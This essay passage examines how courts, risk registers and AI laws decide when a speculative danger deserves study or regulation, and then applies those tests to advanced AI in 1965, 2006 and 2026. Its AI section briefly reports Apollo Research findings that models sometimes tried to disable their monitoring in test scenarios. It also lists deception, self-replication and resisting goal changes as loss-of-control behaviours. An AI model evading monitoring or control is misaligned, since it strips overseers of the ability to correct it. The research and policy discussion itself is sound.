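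In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed. Pfizer sued, and its case had considerable support. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that Denmark, which had already banned virginiamycin, was not yet using the related drugs to treat people. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said that a full risk assessment would have to wait for data on how much resistance passed from livestock to people.

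On 11 September 2002, the Court of First Instance held that EU law's precautionary principle lets the authorities act before anyone has proved that a risk is real or serious. But they may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The court applied the same test that day in a case brought by another manufacturer, Alpharma, and explained that the scientific data available at the time must adequately back up the risk.

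The judges excluded hypothetical risks because scientists cannot prove that an additive will never do harm. If a bare possibility were enough, the authorities could ban any additive. Hansson makes a similar objection to mere possibility arguments, although the judges reached theirs through case law. They cited a 2001 case that Norway had lost after keeping out cornflakes with added vitamins and iron when no proper assessment had shown them to be dangerous.

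Pfizer lost because the Council had more than a hypothesis. It could cite several studies, including one on live rats that offered new evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people. The court also thought the Council had good reason not to wait, because resistance is almost impossible to reverse. The judges let the Council depart from its committee's advice, provided its reasons were at least as scientific as the committee's.

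According to the court's press release, reprinted as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (Times Higher Education, 2002), a risk involves "some probability" that the harm will occur. The judges set no minimum for that probability, which nobody had the figures to calculate. The Council knew a mechanism by which the harm could happen and had evidence that parts of it worked, which can be enough for a ban under this judgment.

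### The British risk register

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it prepares for. The UK government published its current one, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. Officials consult experts and describe each risk as a "reasonable worst-case scenario". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The scenario must also be serious enough to affect the whole country. Officials exclude the extremes because preparing for all of them would leave no money to prepare for floods.

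Each scenario needs a probability. For accidents and natural hazards, officials estimate the chance that the scenario will occur within five years, and for attacks the period is two years, because threats from people change faster. They then place it in one of five bands:

| Score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

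A natural disaster with a 0.2% chance in five years has about a one in 2,500 chance each year. The lowest likelihood band in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) has no lower limit, so a low probability does not by itself exclude a scenario. Experts exclude "highly unlikely" extremes earlier, when they write the scenario, and the government does not say what probability they use as the cutoff. The register also reproduces a scale from the intelligence services on which "highly unlikely" means 5% to 25%, which is confusing because the register includes scenarios far less likely than that.

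The experts can badly misjudge what is plausible. Until 2023 the register's pandemic scenario was a disease like influenza. The 2017 edition listed new infectious diseases separately and suggested that an outbreak might kill up to 100 people in Britain. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000. Officials reduce the risk from such errors by also preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity.

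The register lists AI both as a factor in other emergencies, since it can make cyberattacks faster and easier, and as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden event. The UK government assesses chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025). Officials explain there that the usual probability estimates work less well for problems that last for years and affect many systems at once, so they used published evidence, expert advice and workshops about possible futures instead. They recommend that organisations exploring such futures begin with an exercise in which "nothing is rejected as too improbable".

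The AI entry in that analysis covers bias, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs and help with designing biological weapons, but not people losing control of AI systems. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that a separate AI risk register kept by the science and technology department already covers such scenarios. British officials therefore study loss of control, although the main register does not list it as an emergency. The separate register is a sensible place for a danger whose five-year probability nobody can estimate, as long as emergency planners read both registers.

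### Rules written for AI

California's legislators had to define a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their first attempt in 2024, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), argued that governments need not wait for a disaster, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without seeing one explode. It also reported growing evidence that AI models could help novices make weapons and could escape human control.

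The law that followed, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
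- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and must report serious incidents to the state. The law sets no minimum probability and does not define "foreseeable". It excludes speculation mainly through its list of routes, because a developer can test a model for each of them. The words "materially contribute" also address the problem that divided the judges over nuclear sites. Under that wording, a developer cannot dismiss a risk merely because a terrorist would have to choose to use the model.

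The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, which include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, they must estimate how likely and how severe it is, but they can use words instead of numbers.

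The evidence for the four risks was uneven. About 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, with the backing of some 30 countries. On weapons, it cited a test in which experts preferred one model's plans for making biological agents to plans by people with doctorates 72% of the time. On cyberattacks, it cited AI systems that had found unknown flaws in widely used software. In experiments on manipulation, chatbots had changed people's opinions, but the experiments did not show society-wide harm.

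Loss of control had the weakest evidence. According to the same report, experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time could not cause it, but their views of the next several years ranged from implausible to likely. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that several models, when instructed to pursue a goal, sometimes tried to switch off their monitoring in artificial scenarios. But European legislators had mentioned problems of control in the AI Act's preamble earlier that year, citing the concerns of international bodies. Expert concern therefore put loss of control on the list before most of the test results existed. The code's drafters made the risk more specific by naming testable behaviours that could lead to it, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

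### Mechanisms and probabilities

| Rule | What brings a risk within it | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US worst-case rule, 1978 | Important information about a possible harm is missing and unobtainable | An indication, in any form | Analysis |
| US evidence rule, 1986 | Credible scientific evidence | Optional | Analysis |
| Pfizer judgment, 2002 | Scientific data that make the risk more than conjecture | "Some", with no minimum | A ban is lawful |
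| UK register, 2026 | A plausible scenario with national impact | Required, in one of five bands | Emergency planning |
| UK chronic risks, 2025 | Published evidence and expert judgment | Not used | Long-term planning |
| California's SB 53 | A foreseeable and material risk by a listed route | No minimum | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | One of four named risks, or another the developer identifies | An estimate, which may be in words | Tests and safeguards |

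Most of these rules depend on a credible account of how the harm would happen, and only the UK register's test for emergencies requires a numerical probability. The others still take probability into account. The European judges treated it as part of what "risk" means, and so does the AI Act. Regulators usually want to know that a harm has some real chance of happening, and they accept evidence of a mechanism because they rarely have a reliable estimate of the probability.

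The claim that no law of physics forbids machines more intelligent than people would not meet any of the tests now in force, because it describes neither a harm nor how one could occur. It might have had more effect under the 1978 rule, which CEQ abandoned after eight years. If a federal agency had been approving such a machine, that rule would have required the agency to consider the worst case whenever it lacked important information.

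Researchers do not have to wait for a risk to pass one of these tests before they study it. Requiring evidence first is reasonable for the rules themselves, because even the American ones, which concern only analysis, can delay a project. Independent research does not cause such delays, and it may produce the required evidence. Scientists had to study resistance in animals before the Council could show a court that the danger from virginiamycin was more than hypothetical.

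## Weighing what the analysis costs and what it can find out

Independent research on advanced AI does not delay anyone's construction project, but it does take time and money that could go to studying something else. In 2007 Nordmann based much of his case against speculative ethics, the critics' name for ethical debate about technologies that may never exist, on this diversion of resources. He was writing mainly about philosophers who debated brain implants, mind-reading machines and the end of ageing, but one of his examples was Bostrom's remark that nobody is entitled to assume AI is impossible.

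### The case against speculative ethics

Nordmann calls the mistake he objects to most "foreshortening the conditional". A writer begins with "if this were possible" and goes on as though it were certain. For example, it is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will soon deliver immortality is complicit in murder. In terms of probability, the writer has dropped a factor:

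chance of the consequence = chance that the technology arrives × chance of the consequence if it does

If the technology has a 2% chance of arriving and would then have a 50% chance of causing mass unemployment, the chance of mass unemployment by this route is 1%. Readers who forget that the 50% figure assumes the technology has arrived will overestimate the risk.

Extrapolation can also hide the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell words using brain signals. Patients had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, and at a similar rate of progress they might match natural speech by 2020, according to the minutes. Nordmann objected that no existing trend led from working a spelling device by concentration to communicating thoughts. In 2023, two Californian teams reported implants that let people who had lost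 intelligible speech produce 62 and 78 words a minute. The faster rate is about half the speed of conversation. These implants decode attempted movements of the mouth and throat, so Nordmann was right about communicating thoughts, but a funder who dismissed the forecast in 2007 would have missed an important advance.

His second complaint is that ethical concern is a scarce resource. Some writers had argued that raising an irrelevant worry does less harm than being unprepared. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) replied that this comparison leaves out the value of whatever else the same people could have done. By then the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Yet people writing in the field had mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that can greatly help patients with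 Parkinson's disease but can also alter moods and even personalities.

Finally, Nordmann accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof by asking everyone else to show that they may ignore AI, when people who want society to act on a danger normally have to produce evidence for it. Nordmann compares this to a creationist arguing that because biologists can't prove evolution absolutely, they should accept creationism as one more unproven theory.

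He gives global warming as an example of how to do it properly. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, without assuming any new inventions or scientific breakthroughs. They then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting with a debate about the ethics of "life in a world-under-water".

The history of climate science supports him only in part. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that the world would warm by about 3°C if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Scientists did not agree that human activity was detectably warming the climate until the mid-1990s. If they had waited for a visible trend in temperature before studying its consequences, they would have lost more than fifteen years. But the panel had evidence that carbon dioxide might double, because instruments had recorded it rising since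 1958. The example therefore supports requiring some evidence that a condition may come true before studying its consequences, but not proof that it will.

### What the replies concede

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the focus on speculation is a distraction. She argued that ethicists, scientists and others should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable, whether or not it concerns a current problem. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, proposed a compromise. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies, but that it is never applied ethics. He calls it explorative philosophy, and says it must first make clear what kind of knowledge its assumptions rest on.

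Roache did not think that the exaggerated probabilities caused by foreshortening were by themselves a compelling reason to stop speculating. Roache was right, because an author who drops the "if" from a claim can put it back. Grunwald's condition would require authors to include the "if" from the start, by separating what they know about the future from what they have assumed.

Roache responds to the argument from scarcity that a current problem can still be trivial. She also argues that a rule against speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important ethical projects. She accepts that cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it is bad enough, but such an analysis needs the outcome's probability as well as its value. Anyone who considered only the size of the stakes would have to give priority to whoever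 claimed the largest ones.

Speculative work can be useful even if the technology never arrives. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, describe research on artificial placentas, which cannot yet replace pregnancy. Writers on the subject asked who would be free to choose whether to use one and whom doctors would pressure, and this drew attention to inequalities in how hospitals treat pregnant women now. Nordmann himself says that philosophers may take an improbable scenario seriously enough to learn from it, as long as they do not believe it.

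Grunwald's proposal is most useful on the burden of proof. Someone who explores a future without recommending action asks nothing of the public, and so has much less to prove. In the passage Nordmann quotes, Bostrom concluded only that people should "consider the alternative possibility". Nordmann's complaint would have been decisive if Bostrom had called for a ban.

In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) distinguishes four ways of using the future: predicting it, planning strategically for it, exploring alternatives, and critically examining the futures that people promote. He argues that Nordmann's criticisms mostly concern the first, in which people prepare for what they think they know is coming. The fourth is close to what Nordmann wants ethicists to do.

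Hansson is stricter about scarcity, at least in applied ethics, where he calls unrealistic examples "positively harmful" when they lead people away from urgent problems. He quotes critics who complain that specialists in the ethics of neuroscience wrote about mind-reading scanners while ignoring soldiers' brain injuries and the effects of lifelong exposure to toxins.

He adds a drawback that Nordmann leaves out. A precaution can stay in place after the reasons for it are gone, as happened with precautions against genetically modified organisms and with the lifelong bans on gay and bisexual blood donors. By 2020 quite a few countries had replaced the lifelong ban with a 12-month wait. Others kept it, partly because politicians find it hard to withdraw a measure meant to protect the public.

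### Whether the future distracts people from the present

Critics of research on advanced AI often make the scarcity argument by claiming that the research is a distraction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", then asks why people shouldn't care about both. Nordmann would answer that nobody has time for everything. Researchers can test whether concern about one danger displaces concern about another.

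*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

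Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If these headlines also distracted people, ratings of the immediate harms should have fallen. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

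| Rating of immediate harms | First result | Result in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The first capability result comes from the first experiment, and the other two first results come from the second. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, only the +0.18 was statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction claim. The −0.42 supports the claim and only just missed significance, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The significance level in that experiment implies a true effect on perceived impact between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible but a large one is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause the immediate harms than the existential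 ones.

This is good evidence about what people say after reading a few headlines. But participants can rate both dangers highly, while a foundation with one grant to award or a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutions' choice of agenda. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

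Even if talk of existential risk and neglect of present harms had increased together, one need not have caused the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the charge that this talk feeds hype and investment, which distract from real harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people more worried about existential risk.

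Legislators can deal with both. The EU's AI Act covers discrimination in hiring as well as systemic risks from the most capable models. But that doesn't show how officials divide their time between the two. A direct test would compare grants, hearings and regulators' working hours before and after existential risk became prominent, and would have to separate the effect of talk about existential risk from the effect of ChatGPT's release. Until somebody does this, it remains an open question whether such talk distracts institutions, though the claim that it distracts the public looks weak.

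### When a study pays for itself

A funder can work out how likely a technology has to be before a study of it is worth the money. Let *p* be the chance that the technology arrives, *L* the average loss it would then cause if nobody had studied it, *q* the chance that the study averts that loss, and *C* the study's cost. The study pays for itself if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that a study costs $10 million, has a 1% chance of averting the loss, and concerns a loss of $1 trillion:

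*p* > $10 million ÷ (1% × $1 trillion) = 0.1%

By this calculation, a study of advanced AI would be worth funding even if the technology had only a 1% chance of arriving. The argument over *q* therefore matters more than the argument over whether the technology will arrive.

A study averts the loss only if several things go right. The researchers must study roughly the kind of machine that people eventually build, and they must find a remedy. The people in charge must adopt it, and it must be something that nobody else would have found in time. With invented but not absurd figures:

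*q* = 50% × 20% × 20% × 50% = 1%

The first figure falls fastest when people know little about the design. In 2010, for example, a detailed plan for controlling brain emulations would have been of little help with language models. If the other three figures stay the same, the results are:

| Chance of studying the right kind of machine | *q* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
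| 1 in 50 | 0.04% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002% | 500%, so the study never pays |

The last row gives the best reason not to study a technology that is merely physically possible. Even if the technology were certain to arrive, researchers would almost certainly be studying the wrong version of it. Waiting makes them more likely to study the right version, because the design becomes clearer, but it leaves less time to adopt a remedy. A sensible funder might pay for a small study early, ask the researchers which findings would still hold if the design changed, and spend more as the range of candidate designs narrows.

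Hansson's point about precautions that outlive their reasons belongs on the other side of the calculation. If the $10 million study has a 1% chance of prompting a needless restriction that costs $10 billion, its expected cost rises by $100 million:

*p* > $110 million ÷ (1% × $1 trillion) = 1.1%

The side effect costs ten times as much as the study. Researchers can reduce it by saying in advance what evidence would show their warning was wrong, and asking lawmakers to give any restriction an end date.

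Breaking even shows only that a study is better than leaving the money unspent, and Nordmann objects that another use of the money would be better still. Suppose the same $10 million could buy a 10% chance of ending a present harm that costs $2 billion, which is worth $200 million on average. If advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving, studying it is worth $1 billion when *q* is 1%, but only $40 million when *q* is 0.04%. Both amounts exceed the $10 million spent, but only the first exceeds the value of studying the present harm. So either Nordmann or Roache could be right, depending on how much researchers can find out about advanced AI before anyone builds it.

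### Keeping the "if"

Researchers who know little about a design can still choose questions that don't depend on it. Hannah Maslen gives advice on choosing them in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Speculating about technology in ethics*, where she imagines a completely safe pill that cures fatigue and asks whether a surgeon should have to take it. The example can help us understand what surgeons owe their patients, because its simplicity isolates that question. But the Royal College of Surgeons couldn't use it to decide what to say about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects, works differently in different people and affects how much they need to sleep later.

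Maslen concludes that the more an author has to imagine about a technology, the more theoretical and less practical the conclusions should be. She adds that it is just as bad to rule out a better pill because modafinil has faults.

Taken strictly, her rule would exclude some good advice. Scientists warned against making mirror bacteria even though nobody knows exactly what one would look like. Their argument depended mainly on the reversed molecules that every mirror bacterium would have by definition. A practical recommendation requires knowledge only of the features it depends on. For AI, one such feature is that software is easy to copy, which will be true however the program works.

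The economist Robin Hanson wrote a book in this conditional form, *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", arrive before any other human-level AI and become cheap to run. He then uses ordinary economics and social science to try to describe the resulting world before judging whether it would be a good one. Since anyone could copy a trained worker for the price of the hardware, competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. Most ems would be copies of a small number of very productive people. Many would think far faster than humans, and the economy might double in size every month or so. Humans could no longer compete for most jobs and would have to live off investments or other support.

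Critics have disputed both Hanson's premise and his conclusions. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that emulations would come before other kinds of AI. That objection looks stronger now, since nobody has emulated even a mouse's brain and engineers have made rapid progress on other kinds of AI. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued that buyers would want the most docile workers, so emulations would be more like slaves than like the ambitious professionals in the book.

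The book's length is also a problem. If a conclusion depends on 20 assumptions in a row, each 90% likely given the ones before it, it has only about a 12% chance of being right, even if ems arrive as described. Vivid detail makes this easy to forget, which was Nordmann's complaint about foreshortening. Conclusions that rest on fewer assumptions are safer. The argument about wages assumes little more than cheap copies that can replace workers, so it applies to AI of any kind, and economists can use it without believing in emulations. The account of how ems would choose friends or spend their retirement depends on their having human minds, and is of little use if ems never exist.

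### Preparing for more than one future

A government can look for measures that would help in many scenarios instead of studying one in detail. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will probably spread over decades, as those of earlier technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor.

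Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a new method changes society only after people have turned it into products and reorganised their work around them. Electric generators barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That survey is more than two years old, and the software has improved greatly since. The argument about reorganisation depends less on the quality of the software, although very capable AI could do some of the reorganising itself.

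A critic replied in *AI is not normal technology* that gradual early effects would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair because a technology can spread slowly and still end up unlike anything before it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative risk". By this they mean that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero, but further observation or research could settle the question. The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a speculative risk in early 2025, because it was either on course to hit the Earth or not. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk, because more observation probably will not reveal whether it will happen. Under this definition, calling a risk speculative is a reason to study it, since research may show that there is nothing to fear.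 Such research is harder for AI because, unlike the astronomers tracking the asteroid, AI researchers often do not know which measurements they need.

For policy, they recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. They sort the measures into four groups. Three contain what they call "no regret" policies, which should help whatever AI turns out to be like:

- protecting institutions that any shock might damage, such as a free press
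- building up expertise in government, international cooperation and research on risks
- early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers

These measures do well in the break-even calculation because their value depends little on how the AI is designed. Officials who know how to investigate an AI accident will be useful whether the AI is a language model or something nobody has thought of yet.

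The fourth group is more controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote competition and make powerful AI widely available, including by releasing models that anyone can download and modify. They admit that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Limiting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems that could all fail in the same way. Broad preparation can't resolve this conflict, because the better choice depends on what kind of AI is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend proceeding cautiously with the fourth group and being ready to change course.

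People who expect much faster change have reached similar conclusions about the uncontroversial measures. *Radical Optionality* assumes there is a real possibility of developing AI within ten years that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Because nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, it also recommends building governments' capacity to respond to a broad range of scenarios. A minister can therefore adopt these measures without deciding which view of the future is right.

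Agreement does not guarantee funding, though. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue for building resilience rather than restricting what companies may release, but acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

Even with broad preparation, someone must watch for the cases it doesn't cover. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the normal-technology view is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, although he denies that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. A government that follows his advice will therefore need a few researchers to work out what the start of such a discontinuity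 would look like, so that it knows when to change course.

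## The tests applied to AI in 1965, 2006 and 2026

People worried about machines that build better machines long before any computer could hold a conversation. In 1951 Turing thought it probable that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Because the argument began so early, advanced AI is a good case for the tests from the earlier sections: whether physics allows the technology, whether anyone has proved it impossible, whether there is a route to building it, whether the bare possibility favours one conclusion over its opposite, how probable it is, and whether a study would find anything useful. To be fair to the people deciding at the time, each verdict should be based only on what they could have known.

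### 1965

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then argued:

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
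3. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves people far behind.

Each generation of machines could be harder to improve than the last, as in Chalmers's example of gains that shrink until they stop. The intelligence explosion therefore might not happen, although Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow.

Good took physical possibility for granted, since brains exist. The only serious attempt to prove him wrong was Lucas's argument from Gödel, which fails for reasons logicians could already give. A more common objection was that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to. Good answered this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) with a program's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. If the equal sides are OA and OB, triangle AOB is congruent to its mirror image,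 BOA, so the angles at A and B are equal. He thought some of the program's proofs were better than any its programmers would have found.

The route was much weaker, as Good admitted that he had no blueprint. He guessed that the machine would contain a huge artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters instead of wires, and that people would teach it like a child, through language, reward and punishment. In 1962 he had named three stages, the first of which nobody had completed by 1965: build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times as much to reach a human baby, then spend a little more to reach the baby Newton.

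The possibility also pointed both ways. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, yet he conceded that it might make the human race redundant. He put its value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom another economist had valued at £100 billion or more, but added that "the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it:

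Cost: £100 billion ÷ 1,000 = £100 million

Value: £100 billion × 1,000,000 = £100 quadrillion

Chance of success at which the project breaks even: 1 in a billion

This argument has the same weakness as Pascal's bargain with the mugger. It also works only if the value is positive, and Good had just said he did not know whether it was.

Good's probabilities were guesses. In 1962 he suggested that the machine would be built in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build it before 2000. A cautious reader would have put the chance lower and expected that a study would probably concern the wrong design. If researchers had one chance in 1,000 of studying the right kind of machine, the $10 million study in the earlier calculation would have broken even only if advanced AI was at least 50% likely. A $10,000 paper that did a tenth as much good would have needed a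 probability of only 0.5%. This is a good case for a few papers like Good's, but not for an institute.

### 2006

By 2006 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, and the predicted dates for an ultraintelligent machine, 1978 and 2000, had passed without one. Deutsch had strengthened the argument from physics by stating the simulation principle precisely. Penrose had revived Lucas's argument without fixing its flaws.

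The biggest change was in hardware. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computing and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, expected that faster hardware would not be enough without new insights. So in 2006 the hardware was nearly ready, but nobody could name the steps needed to create the software.

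Nordmann attacked speculative ethics the following year, and one of his examples was machine agency. He objected to the argument that lawmakers should rewrite criminal law so that courts can punish machines, in case intelligent machines come to act more and more on their own. He attributed this proposal to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others. Nordmann was right to object, because rewriting criminal law is policy, and no one in 2007 could have said what the new law should cover. His objection has much less force against Bostrom, who wanted only attention to the subject.

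The best evidence of what experts thought comes from a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, all researchers, including the chairs Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. After months of discussion by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of modifying DNA in 1975. The chairs limited the comparison because the biologists had faced sudden progress, while AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing".

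Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems. Still, members agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on how to understand and verify what complex software might do. Some also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" and assess how likely the different kinds were.

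So even the sceptics supported study. Their scepticism was reasonable given how slowly the field was moving, but the interim report gives neither a probability nor an argument for it. It was also odd to plan to reassure people that an event was unlikely when some members thought it still needed a definition.

The panel was bolder about misuse. Members knew of no criminals or hostile governments using AI to attack computers or spy on people, but they could imagine how malware might exploit machine learning, and they recommended research before there was any evidence of such attacks. They accepted a possible harm with a clear mechanism as enough reason for study, as do most of the regulators in the earlier section.

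Expert opinion then changed quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalls that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He reports that by then a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. A funder who turned down a large programme in 2009 could have named working machine perception at the time as the discovery to watch for.

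### 2026

AI now passes most of the tests much more easily. AI systems have won contests in mathematics and programming and gone on to original research, so nobody needs an argument from physics to show that machines can do such work. The arguments that claim to prove advanced AI impossible are no better than before. Engineers keep producing more capable systems by training large neural networks on text and then on tasks, and companies have the motive and the money to continue.

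The tests of specificity and probability are harder. Regulators have named particular harms, such as help with biological weapons, but experts still disagree greatly about the chance of a catastrophe. The value of a study has risen most. Researchers in 1965 had perhaps one chance in 1,000 of studying the right kind of machine, but researchers today can experiment on the machines people use.

| Date | Study | Programme | Policy |
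|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Yes: a paper was cheap, and the question of control did not depend on the design | No: nobody knew which kind of machine to study | No: Good's own argument supported both building the machine and avoiding it |
| 2006 | Yes: hardware was catching up with the brain, and no impossibility proof worked | A small one, on verifying complex software, which would be useful whatever form AI took | No: nobody could say what the rules should restrict |
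| 2026 | Yes, most of all on self-improvement | Yes: researchers can test real systems | Yes, for harms with a known mechanism; wider restrictions need more evidence |

The verdict on a programme in 2006 is the most debatable. Someone who shared the panel's scepticism could have rejected even a small programme, though the panel wanted more research on verification. The case for a programme depends partly on whether anyone could have learned something in advance that proved true of real AI.

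### Predicting how agents would cheat

Muehlhauser and Hibbard argued in 2014 that exploratory engineering could predict the behaviour of whole classes of future AI agents from their mathematical structure. They wanted to add it to the two main methods engineers then had for making AI safe, mathematical proof and testing, which both require a particular system that already exists. Their model was computer security. In 1973 Butler Lampson had used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles, and this gave security researchers a definite problem to work on.

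To show that the stakes were real, they cited the automated trading programs that lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in one day in August 2012. No one intended the loss, and the programs traded too fast for people to check each decision.

Their theoretical agents were relatives of AIXI. AIXI considers every computable universe that fits what it has observed so far and gives simpler universes more weight. It then chooses the plan with the highest score:

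score of a plan = sum over possible universes of (weight of the universe × reward the plan would bring there)

Muehlhauser and Hibbard relied on versions of the theoretical agent AIXI that need only finite computation, one of which could play Pac-Man. They acknowledged that some experts doubted that approximating AIXI was a promising path to human-level AI. But they thought such agents shared an important feature with future systems, which would also have to explore the world and learn a model of it.

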